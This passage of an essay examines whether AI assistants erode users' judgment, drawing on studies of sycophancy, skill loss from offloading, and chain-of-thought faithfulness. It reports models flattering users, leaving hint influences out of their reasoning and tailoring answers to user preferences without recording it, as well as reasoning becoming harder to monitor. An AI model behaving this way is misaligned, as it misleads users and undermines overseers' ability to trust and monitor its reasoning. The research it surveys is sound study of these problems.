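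Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with about 800 people in each. In one, participants read about an imaginary quarrel and an AI response to it. In the other, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version of the model. In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imaginary quarrel. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

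Participants gave these ratings straight after a short exchange, and the experiments did not check who later apologised. It is more awkward for this view that the non-sycophantic model influenced people too. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the participants' own quarrels, and a model that talks someone into apologising may have displaced her judgment as much as one that talks her out of it. The models did differ in how they influenced people. The sycophantic one mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view, so its users had less to base a judgment on, whichever answer was right.

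An assistant with a memory could make this worse by tailoring its answers to what a particular user likes to hear. It could also help, since it might have a record of three similar quarrels she has described in a year. Cheng and colleagues did not test either possibility. According to Anthropic, sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, which suggests that companies can resist the incentive when they try. Anthropic also warns that removing sycophancy would not be enough, because users would still ask Claude to decide for them.

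### What the provider gains

An assistant can also capture a user because steering her is profitable. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy when it keeps people coming back. Even a company that doesn't intend to deceive anyone will tend to keep the flattery if it measures success by how often people return and changes whatever makes them return less.

Advertising creates a different conflict, because the advertiser may want something the user would not like even at the time. In the wine-list example, a label on the paid mention would let the diner discount it. An assistant's general tendency to steer conversations toward things people can buy would be much harder to label.

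The user's investment in her assistant gives the provider another advantage. After two years, the assistant has a record of the winter, the sister and the flat, and a rival would have to start again unless she could take that history with her. She may therefore stay with an assistant she has begun to distrust. Even if all its answers are honest, she is less free to go elsewhere for advice. A provider that wanted her to remain the judge would make it easy to leave, though companies are not known for doing this.

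These arguments about incentives do not show that any particular company steers its users in this way. The incentives can also work in the user's favour, since a company that relies on subscriptions loses money when people regret its assistant's advice and cancel. But, like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, this protects the user only against advice she comes to regret.

### An adviser that asks questions

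The best-known design for keeping the user in charge, the "Socratic" assistant, predates current assistants. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes it and compares it with two other ways AI might help people make moral decisions. In "exhaustive" enhancement, the machine decides and people obey. In "auxiliary" enhancement, a person tells the machine which values she holds and how she ranks them, and it recommends the options that fit them. The Socratic assistant questions her and leaves the judgement to her.

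Lara and Deckers's criticism of the auxiliary kind applies fairly well to personalised assistants. An assistant that remembers the woman's preferences and uses them to recommend a job does roughly what they describe. They object that she need not understand how the recommendation follows from her values, so she would be no better at deciding if the machine stopped working, and that the machine has no reason to question the values she gave it. Sharma and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that a model that retained a user's values might be less likely to distort her judgment. Both views could be right, because a stored list of values can stop an assistant from substituting its own but can also hold the user to what she thought two years ago.

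The user of the Socratic assistant begins by proposing a solution. The assistant then asks whether the facts support it, whether she is using an important word in two senses, and whether her reasons contradict each other. It tells her about the main positions in ethics and warns her if her conclusion departs sharply from common sense. It might also point out that she is exhausted or has not eaten. It waits until she has decided before advising her on how to carry out the decision.

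Lara and Deckers cite an early program about Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. The program asks the user whether the doctors should let him die, shows interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and keeps asking. The user can change her mind several times and can always see what changed it.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, defend the Socratic design by distinguishing deference from inspiration. Someone defers to a friend if she takes his word that it is raining, but he inspires her belief if he points out of the window and she sees for herself. Unlike deference, inspiration works even when the source is unreliable. They imagine a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke prompts her to think back, and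 she finds a real mistake that he knew nothing about.

This is a strong point in favour of questions, because assistants have less information about their users than they appear to. A prediction that the woman will regret moving is only as reliable as the evidence and method behind it. The question "What was different about the two summers?" could help her even if the assistant could not answer it.

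It is less clear that a questioning assistant would be neutral. Lara and Deckers want a system without any values from its designers, but they also want it to press users for evidence and consistency. They argue earlier in the paper that logic alone does not show that consistency is good, and that a computer would value it only if programmed to. Their assistant would therefore have at least one built-in value. That value is fairly harmless, but someone still has to choose which inconsistencies to raise. An assistant that questioned every reason for moving and none of the reasons for staying could lead the woman to stay, and she would feel that she had reached that conclusion by herself.

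A suggestion phrased as a question can also work as an instruction, as Landes and colleagues note of "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" An assertion can inspire a user who treats it as a claim to argue with. The difference depends on the user's attitude, which a designer can encourage but not guarantee.

This view is difficult to put into practice because judging is hard work. Landes and colleagues concede that thinking through moral problems is draining, that people dislike having their inconsistencies pointed out, and that taking advice is easy. Kang's diary tool for actors, which asked questions but did not write for them, suggests that people will sometimes accept such an assistant, though actors who keep a diary in character presumably want to do that work. Someone who asked for help with a job offer and got a long discussion instead of advice might reasonably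 switch to a different app.

### Choosing to defer

She might also object that nobody appointed the designers to protect her from her own wishes. People hand over decisions all the time, and judging everything themselves would make them miserable. Sharma and colleagues accept that users may rate these conversations highly because they have a lasting desire to defer.

Deference also lets people know far more than they could check. Landes and colleagues give the example of why the sky is blue, which most of us happily accept from physicists. They object mainly to deference about morality. Someone who knows that an act is wrong, but not why, won't know how to judge a slightly different case, and she won't be able to explain her decision to the people it affects. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, similarly argues that AI would do more than human teaching to make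 people more moral only if it increased their capacity to decide reflectively.

The line between facts and values does not settle every case. Suppose the woman knows that she panics in winter, and in July she tells the assistant to hold her to whatever she decides before October. In December she defers to it on the sort of question that this view reserves for her. She is still the judge, because she made the judgment in July, when she was better placed to make it. A religious person who chooses an adviser from her own tradition has done something similar. And Sharma and colleagues think that when someone is in acute danger, getting her to safety should come before her empowerment.

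The view can therefore allow much deference, as long as the person has chosen it, knows roughly what she has handed over and can take it back. The users who asked Claude for one message after another may never have chosen this. They may have started with a difficult text to an ex-partner and kept going. An assistant could ask now and then whether the arrangement still suits them, as Sharma and colleagues suggest. This would be far less tiresome than questioning them about their reasoning before every text.

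### Changing someone's values for the better

An assistant that improves its user's values is a harder case. Good friends and good novels do this too, and most people are grateful to them. Anthropic's summary describes disempowerment as a shift in value judgments away from those a person actually holds. Taken literally, that would count against a conversation that talked someone out of racism. Sharma and colleagues can avoid this result because they hold that people discover their values and may have been wrong about them. But they also warn that an assistant risks disempowering the user if it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, even if the aim is to help. Lara and Deckers argue that dialogue makes a change of values more likely, and they count this in favour of the Socratic assistant.

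The person's approval is not a reliable test of whether the change was good. The user whose assistant taught her to see every change as a risk would approve wholeheartedly afterwards, while the racist, if asked beforehand, would have refused an improvement.

It seems better to look at how the change came about. Suppose the woman has always put promotion first. The assistant asks her to name the best days of the past two years, and she notices that none of them involved work and begins to care less about promotion. Now suppose instead that the assistant has spoken warmly of stability and a little coolly of ambition in hundreds of answers, and she ends up with the same new priorities. She had a reason she could consider and reject only in the first case, where she might have decided, for example, that her best days at work were still to come.

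A legitimate change, then, works through reasons or experiences that the person can examine, and it survives when she learns how it happened and hears the case against it. She could apply part of this test herself by asking the assistant to make the strongest case for ambition. The test also explains why good intentions are not enough. If the assistant's habit of praising stability made her happier, that would be luck, because the same method would have worked just as well for someone who wanted her to buy a flat.

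The test is imprecise, because the assistant chose to ask about her best days rather than her proudest ones, and that choice could have influenced her answer. Friends and novelists make similar choices, and no test could rule them out without ruling out conversation. But an assistant can have the same conversation with millions of people. If it gently nudged all its users towards stability, each of them might pass the test, and the company would still have changed what a great many people want.

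People who hold this view should therefore give up the idea that a person's values must stay the same. They only need to claim that she is the one who changes them.

### The job offer

Anthropic illustrates the three distortions with someone who is wondering whether to quit a job, an example that applies easily to the woman comparing two offers. The assistant would distort her beliefs if it misled her about how well the new job suited her, and her value judgments if it got her to weigh salary above the things she cares about. The comparison instead led her to give salary less weight, through figures she could check and a conclusion she drew herself. On this view, it counts as augmentation, and would even if she forgot the method within a month.

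When the assistant predicts regret, it claims to know something that nobody can know for certain, and it answers the question that she most needs to answer herself. The prediction could still help her as one consideration among several, especially if the assistant asked for her own forecast first, but if she treats it as the verdict, she has stopped judging. If the prediction is flattery, she has also been captured, and she would probably have rated the response positively.

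Once she has decided, the assistant can draft the letter, since even the Socratic assistant would help her carry out her decision. If she hasn't decided, the case is like that of the public comment about the forest, except that the letter might say what she would have wanted to say. If it does, she would not be disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition, because the action fits her values. Someone who insists that she must be the judge would still object, because she found out what she had chosen by reading the letter.

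She has to do more under this view than under the others. She may judge badly on the evening when she is frightened of moving, and the assistant would still leave the decision to her. It can tell her that it is late and suggest that she sleep on it, but it cannot weigh the job against the city for her. She has to be able to do that herself, and after two years of help she may be out of practice.

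## Whether people lose ability they need when the assistant does the work

Researchers can test whether assistance has left people out of practice by taking the assistant away and seeing what they can do alone. A loss of ability might not matter to the woman with the job offer, because she may never have to decide anything without her assistant. Similarly, many drivers can't find their way without satellite navigation, but most of them always have it with them.

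Psychologists call it "cognitive offloading" when people give a mental task to something outside their heads. Cash and colleagues report that people who can store information on a computer while learning it are less likely to remember it later, at least partly because they put in less effort. AI can also take over the work of finding and summarising the information. In one experiment that Cash and colleagues describe, people learned about a topic from either Google searches or an AI system, then advised a friend without any help. Those who had used AI spent less time learning, learned less and gave shorter advice, which raters found less helpful.

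### Taking the assistant away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. The researchers gave some participants an AI assistant for one set of problems, removed it, and compared their performance on three more problems with that of people who had never had it. The sessions were short, and the third experiment took about 13 minutes.

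In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems before the final three. Those who had used the assistant solved fewer of the final problems and skipped more. But losing the assistant partway through might itself have disrupted them, and the control group had lost nothing. The second experiment, with 667 people, therefore gave the control group a panel of worked examples that also disappeared before the end. It began with three practice problems to check that the groups started out equally good at fractions. The third experiment, with 201 people, used multiple-choice questions about short texts, from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

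The table gives the average share of the final three problems that people solved and skipped in the second and third experiments. The row for everyone with AI in the fractions experiment is calculated from the group averages, using group sizes inferred from the published statistics.

| Group | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, no AI | 77% | 7% |
| Fractions, everyone with AI | about 71% | about 10% |
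| Fractions, used AI for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Fractions, used AI for hints | 76% | 5% |
| Fractions, had AI but did not use it | 89% | 7% |
| Reading, no AI | 89% | 1% |
| Reading, AI | 76% | 8% |

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so giving up could explain up to about half of the 13-point gap in reading. Participants received the same payment however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by giving up. Someone who skips a fractions problem under those conditions might well keep working on a decision about her own life.

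A control group can also look better because its weaker members have dropped out, and people struggling with fractions alone have more reason to leave than people with an assistant. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the participants who had solved all three practice problems. The control group still did better, 85 per cent to 78, but the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

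They also report a decline among people who used the assistant for answers, who scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the practice problems, while the control group scored about the same on both. But the practice problems needed only one operation and two of the three final problems needed more, so people who had learned nothing in between would probably do worse on the final ones. One of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also come up earlier, when the assistant was available. The control group had to work it out then, while some of the others may only have copied 11/20 into the box. The control group's extra practice could produce much of the gap without anybody losing an ability.

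Liu and colleagues also suspect that working alone feels slower and harder after an assistant has answered several questions in seconds, which would make people quicker to give up and keener to ask for help next time. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they are capable of. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test either directly. Participants took the final test as soon as they lost the assistant, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

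### People who asked only for hints

The table shows that people who used the assistant for hints solved about as many of the final problems as the control group and skipped slightly fewer. This doesn't establish that hints are safe, because these people chose to use the assistant that way and may have differed from those who asked for answers.

The groups did about equally well on the practice problems, which suggests that they started with similar skill. But three easy problems can't measure how much people like mathematics or how readily they give up. People who enjoy working things out are probably more likely to ask for hints rather than answers, and to persevere once the assistant is taken away.

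The results of the people who ignored the assistant are a good reason to take this possibility seriously. They worked alone, as the control group did, and without the panel of worked examples. Yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems, against the control group's 77 per cent. The assistant can't have taught them fractions, because they didn't consult it, so they probably differed from the control group to begin with. There were only about 37 of them, but the same kind of difference could explain the good results of the people who asked for hints.

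In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert found a similar difference among 52,000 people on an online chess platform, where the better players sought feedback from AI more often. Simply comparing players who used it with players who didn't would therefore attribute to the AI skill the players already had. Riedl and Bogert also found that people were much more likely to ask for feedback after doing well, although feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse.

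### Trials that assigned the kind of help

To measure the effect of hints, researchers have to assign them at random. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did something like this in a trial published in 2025, in which high school students learned a new mathematical concept. According to Cash and colleagues, some students practised with a chatbot that would solve the problems for them, some with a version designed to probe what they knew and fill the gaps, and some without AI. During practice, students with the plain chatbot did better than those without AI, but they did worse on a later test that everyone took alone. Students with the tutoring version did no worse on that test than those who had practised without AI.

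This trial is better evidence than the hint group's results in the fractions experiment, because the students didn't choose which kind of help they got. It shows that the design of an assistant can prevent the harm. But the tutor's students had extra help during practice and did only as well as students who had none, so the trial doesn't show that the tutor taught them more than they would have learned without it.

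Knowledge at Wharton describes a longer trial in chess clubs that Bastani later worked on with Stefanos Poulidis and Osbert Bastani. More than 200 students trained for three months with a program that gave them tips at important moments in a game. The researchers randomly assigned some students to a version in which they could also press a button to see the best move. Students without the button improved by 64 per cent, and those with it by 30 per cent. The researchers still found a difference when they tested the students again weeks after the training ended.

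The students with the button used it sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. They knew this was bad for their chess. One said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." Strong players overused it too, and those who played for enjoyment were only somewhat better at holding back. So telling people to use an assistant wisely may not be enough.

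Both groups improved, so the button slowed the students' learning but didn't leave them worse than when they began. The trial had no group without tips, so it can't show whether the automatic tips were better than none.

Other researchers are trying to build assistants that teach better than a general chatbot. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that people who used a system designed for learning gained 0.56 standard deviations more than people who used a plain assistant. The system's advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers measured both results immediately after the lesson.

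### Skills people already have

Most of these experiments are about learning, and a person who learns less has not lost an ability she already had. The woman could weigh one job against another before she used an assistant, so the worry is that this skill will decay.

Cash and colleagues describe a group of doctors who were given an AI tool for colonoscopies. In the three months before they got it, the doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in about 28.4 per cent of patients. Over the next three months, they had the tool for some examinations, chosen at random. In the examinations without it, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of patients, about a fifth fewer than before.

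Cash and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that the doctors' skill may have decayed. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients. Three months also seems a short time in which to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may have kept the skill but looked less carefully once they were used to having help, which would be just as bad for a patient whose growth they missed.

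The best-known study of people doing something they could already do is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions, each using ChatGPT or a similar system, a search engine, or no tools. The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and measured connectivity, roughly how far activity in different parts of the brain varies together. Connectivity was strongest in people writing without tools and weakest in those using AI, who also had trouble quoting from their own essays.

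People who write less of an essay unsurprisingly do less of the mental work and remember less of it. A fourth session was more relevant to lost ability, because those who had used AI now wrote without it, and those who had written without tools got AI. The former AI users showed reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were less engaged.

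Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, split between the two arrangements. Less connectivity doesn't by itself show that an essay is worse. The former AI users had also missed three sessions of practice at writing these essays unaided, which might explain the difference without any lasting harm. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports other scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment. The study is weak evidence that using an assistant damages people's ability to write, and it doesn't show that their brains have deteriorated.

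Even if people lose particular skills, they may keep the basic capacities those skills depend on, such as attention and working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. Cash and colleagues expect these capacities to be more resilient because attempts to train them have mostly failed. People get better at the exercises they practise, but not much better at thinking in general. Cash and colleagues reason that if years of brain-training games can't raise a person's working memory, an assistant may not lower it much either.

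This is reassuring, but it is an inference rather than a finding about AI. A capacity that is hard to improve could still decline if neglected for long. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to improve basic abilities modestly, and leave open what effect decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might have. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) is more pessimistic and suggests that habitual offloading may use up "cognitive reserve", the brain's ability to keep working well despite ageing or damage. There is fairly good evidence so far that people can miss out on particular skills, but only poor evidence that they become generally less intelligent.

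### Satellite navigation

Suppose that ten years with an assistant leaves the woman worse at deciding alone. A defender of the permissive view might see no problem with this. A driver who has used satellite navigation for ten years might struggle to cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map, and she probably doesn't mind. David Krakauer complained that people who use such tools are no better without them than when they started, but that matters only to people who have to do without them. Sharma and colleagues similarly see nothing disempowering about forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

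The usual reply is that the device might fail. How much this should worry someone depends on how likely failure is and what would follow. A mountain rescuer should be able to read a map, whereas a commuter with a flat battery can ask for directions. The woman could ask friends about the job if her assistant were unavailable for a day. But if the company closed the service, she would lose both the assistant and its record of her life, possibly when she was too out of practice to replace either.

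Even a satellite navigation device that never failed would not settle the question for assistants, because navigation is an unusually easy case. The driver chooses the destination and the device works out the route. She can see if it has taken her to the wrong street or is directing her into a river, even if she knows nothing about maps. The woman with the job offer is asking for help in deciding what to aim for. If she turns the job down on her assistant's advice, no later outcome will show her whether the advice was right.

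Assistants also handle a much wider range of mental work. Pillay (2026), writing in TIME, contrasts AI with earlier tools that took over separate mental processes, as notebooks did for memory and calculators for computation. A driver who can't read a map can still use her other mental abilities to judge the route, but someone who takes every kind of question to the same assistant may have fewer abilities left to judge its answers.

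Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues accept that people can leave fractions to a calculator, but argue that children have to understand them before they can learn algebra. A child who lets an assistant do her fractions may therefore end up unable to do other things, such as algebra, that she never asked it to do. This is a good reason to worry about pupils, but a weaker one to worry about the woman, an adult who has already learned to make decisions. She might still miss the chance to get better at making them.

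Some people also want to be able to do a thing themselves. A student who wants to beat her friend at chess doesn't get what she wants if a program chooses her moves, even if it is the best program available and she can always use it. Few people feel this way about finding the ring road, but many probably do about deciding where to live, and for them a perfect adviser would not make up for losing the ability.

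### The skills needed to check an assistant

The most serious loss would be the ability to tell when the assistant is wrong. Constant access to the assistant does not make up for this, because people who can't spot its mistakes then have more chances to act on them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this kind of skill in programmers. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

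The engineers who used AI scored 50 per cent on average, and those who coded by hand scored 67 per cent. Anthropic, which presents the trial as its own research, says the AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So on average, the AI users learned a good deal less and saved very little time.

The quiz focused on the skills needed to supervise code written by AI, such as reading it, understanding the ideas behind it and finding errors. The gap was largest for finding errors. The engineers who worked by hand had made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that this taught them to recognise errors. If so, people who make fewer mistakes because they use an assistant may be less able to notice when the assistant makes one.

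Some engineers who used AI still scored well. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use. Four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 per cent, and four who kept asking it to debug or check their code averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, close to the engineers without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code averaged 86 per cent.

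That last pattern is attractive because it would let people hand over the work and still learn from it. But only two people followed it, and they chose how to use the assistant, as the hint-takers did in the fractions experiment. An engineer who already half understood the subject would have found it easier to ask good questions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also notes that the groups were small and that Shen and Tamkin reported no formal test of the differences. The trial is good evidence that access to AI reduced learning on average, but it can't reliably show which ways of using AI avoid that loss.

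A user doesn't need every skill the assistant has. Anthropic expects remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as AI writes more code, and the woman doesn't need to be able to write a neat comparison of two jobs. She does need to notice if the rent looks implausible, the comparison leaves out her friends, or the prediction of regret is based on one winter and leaves out two summers. For that she has to remember her life reasonably well and have some idea of what she wants from it. A second assistant could check the arithmetic, but it would know no better than the first whether loneliness still frightens her.

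She also has to take the trouble to check. Liu and colleagues found that people were more willing to skip problems after having help, and they may be just as willing to skip checking when the answer is already on the screen. The experiments did not measure checking, so this is only a suspicion. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), which draws on a survey of 299 students, describes a possible "cognitive debt cycle" in which people who delegate their thinking become less able to do it alone, and so delegate more. Students who were more senior or had more experience with AI were not automatically more careful. But one survey can't show a cycle developing over time, and students who found the work hard may have delegated more from the beginning.

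People's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether they still have these skills. In a study of 1,923 adults by Sarah Baldeo, reported by Business News This Week, 58 per cent agreed that AI had done most of the thinking in a set of simulated work tasks. Participants who changed, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions were more confident in their own reasoning. Their confidence may have been justified, but the study relied on self-reports, and people who are already confident may be more willing to challenge the AI's suggestions.

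Teachers can train people to check AI output. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes an exercise in which students worked with AI-generated code containing deliberate errors. About 64 per cent agreed that they understood their own code better than code from AI. The students also reported practising reading, tracing and repairing a plausible program, which is much the same skill that the engineers in the Trio trial had missed. An assistant could set its regular users such exercises, but few people would want deliberate mistakes in career advice.

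### Starting from the user's own reasons

An assistant can also keep people in practice by having them reason first. Researchers tried this in an experiment where participants made investment decisions with two assistants. RecommendAI suggested what to do, as most assistants would, while ExtendAI built its response on the participant's own reasons for a decision.

ExtendAI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better decisions, while RecommendAI took less effort and gave people more ideas that were new to them. Offering fewer new ideas is a drawback of ExtendAI. If the woman explained her decision in terms of salary and rent, an assistant that built on her explanation might help her reason about both and never mention friends, while a recommendation that didn't start from her explanation might remind her of them.

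She could get some of both by writing down her reasons, asking the assistant to build on them, and only then asking what it would recommend. That would take longer than asking for advice straight away, and the chess students' experience with the button suggests that she might soon skip to the last step. The investment results also come from decisions people made with help, so they don't show that either assistant would make anyone better at investing alone.

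### Two years with an assistant that remembers

Few of these experiments lasted long. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts* describes a longer one, a randomised trial by Barcaui, in which students who had used ChatGPT as a study aid scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later than students who had studied in the traditional way. The chess trial lasted three months, but its program gave only one kind of help with one game. Nobody has run a comparable trial of a general assistant that people consult for years about their work, money and families.

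*PAUSE* (2026) reports on 3.2 million interactions from ten years of ordinary use of a tutoring system. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This fits the experiments and suggests that the harm can last outside the laboratory. But nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, and education changed in other ways over the decade, so something else may explain the lower scores.

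The effect of personalisation is even less clear, because none of these experiments compared an assistant that remembered its users with an otherwise identical one that didn't. The chess program came closest to adapting to people. Poulidis reports in *Research platform overview* that it matched its playing strength to each student's level. But it did this for both groups, so the trial can't show whether the matching helped.

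An assistant's memory of its user could help her keep her skills. The chess researchers suggest matching the amount of help to a person's ability and motivation, and making her wait, perhaps for 30 seconds, before she sees a hint. An assistant that knew what the woman could already do alone might take over the rent calculation and leave her to decide how much the money mattered. It would need a record of what she can do without help, which is hard to build if she always uses the assistant.

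The assistant's memory could also take away some of the practice she still gets. If it had no stored information about her, she would have to describe the two jobs, explain why she was hesitating and decide which parts of her life were relevant. People often find out what they think by explaining a problem to someone who hasn't heard it before. But her assistant already has the details about the flat, the sister and the winter, so she can just ask what she should do.

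## Whether users can see an assistant's goals and reasoning

If the woman asked her assistant why it advises her to stay, it would certainly give her a reason, perhaps that new places have made her lonely before. That reason can help her judge the advice only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer, including one it reached in some other way.

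### Planted hints

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting something that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they start with questions that a model answers correctly. They add a hint that suggests a particular wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to it. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to hit on the hinted answer by chance. Another model then reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint's influence:

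faithfulness score = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 80 of them, the score is 40 per cent.

Early scores were low. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when Yanda Chen and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so length isn't a reliable sign that reasoning is faithful.

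Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on the model's developer and training method than on its size. Models scored 53.9 per cent on hints designed to provoke sycophancy, lower than on most other hints. This is a problem for the woman because flattery is one of the things she would most like an explanation to reveal.

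The exact percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on the sycophancy hints some methods agreed little more often than they would by chance. It is safer to conclude only that models often leave out something that changed their answer. Users also cannot count on newer models being easier to read, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

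People who read only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. The study searched for keywords, so it would also have counted reasoning that mentioned the hint only to dismiss it.

Planted hints are usually wrong, whereas most of the information an assistant has about its user is meant to help. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, an assistant might well mention a suspicious instruction in a document but not a note about the woman's bad winter.

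### Which steps mattered

Reasoning can mention everything relevant and still not show what decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered when small models solved mathematics problems. They cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model finish it 50 times from there, to see how often it reached its original answer. This gave them a number for every step:

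importance of a step = chance of the original answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry solution, the model twice remarked, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first remark changed nothing. The second led it to a wrong sign and raised the chance that it would give its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent, an importance of 0.42. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text, the models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed.

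Models may also settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the written reasoning of nine open-weight models with signs of an answer in their internal activity. The two often did not match, most commonly because the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled on an answer. The paper does not conclude that written reasoning is useless, and it notes that its measure may miss answers that the network represents in more complicated ways.

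Research that Du and colleagues cite suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. Subtracting two rents from two salaries and comparing the results may well require written steps, so the woman has some reason to trust the reasoning behind that comparison. Predicting regret requires no such steps. The assistant could arrive at the prediction first and then write a paragraph about her sister, the winter and the flat, and she couldn't tell from the paragraph which of them had affected the prediction.

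### Tailoring that goes unrecorded

One influence for a personalised assistant to disclose is what it knows about its user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether 15 open-weight models recorded it when they tailored an answer to someone's preferences. The study used two-sided questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave the models information about which side the user would favour.

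The information came from a profile, emails, work messages, personal notes or browsing history. In some versions it was part of the user's message, and in others the model received it from a tool, much as an assistant does when it looks something up. It either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it from the raw material. Gema and colleagues then calculated how often an answer took the user's side although the reasoning recorded no decision to do so:

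unrecorded tailoring = share of answers on the user's side × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

Suppose an assistant takes the user's side in half its answers, and its reasoning records that decision in 40 per cent of those. The share of all answers that take the user's side without recording the decision is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent.

All 15 models recorded the decision to tailor their answers less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came from a tool, depending on the model. This matters for assistants with memories because the user doesn't know which of her old remarks the assistant has retrieved.

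Some answers may have matched the user's side by coincidence, since there were only two. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the information. Their standard is also strict, because the reasoning must state a decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the user's politics and then agreeing with her doesn't pass. A second model graded the same reasoning more leniently but found the same main differences.

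Asking the models for disclosure worked poorly. Gema and colleagues instructed them to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap in unrecorded tailoring between preferences from tools and preferences in the user's own message narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring became more common when the preference was in the user's message.

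### Reading the user model

Researchers can also look for a user model in the network's internal activity rather than in its reasoning. They do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity. To build a probe for education, for example, they collect conversations with users whose education they know and record the network's activity at the end of each conversation as a long list of numbers. They then find a weight for each number so that the weighted total separates users with one level of education from the rest. For a new conversation, the probe converts the total into a probability that the user belongs to that group.

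*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that showed ordinary users the output of such probes. It ran on an open model from Meta and displayed the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat. Each estimate had a confidence percentage and changed as the conversation went on. The researchers had no suitable collection of real conversations, so they trained the probes on conversations in which language models played the users.

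People could also change a trait by setting it to 100 or 0 per cent and asking for a new answer. The system then added a vector to the network's activity, much as Carter and Nielsen's font tool adds a vector to make a letter bolder. This could change the answers in troubling ways. When someone asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

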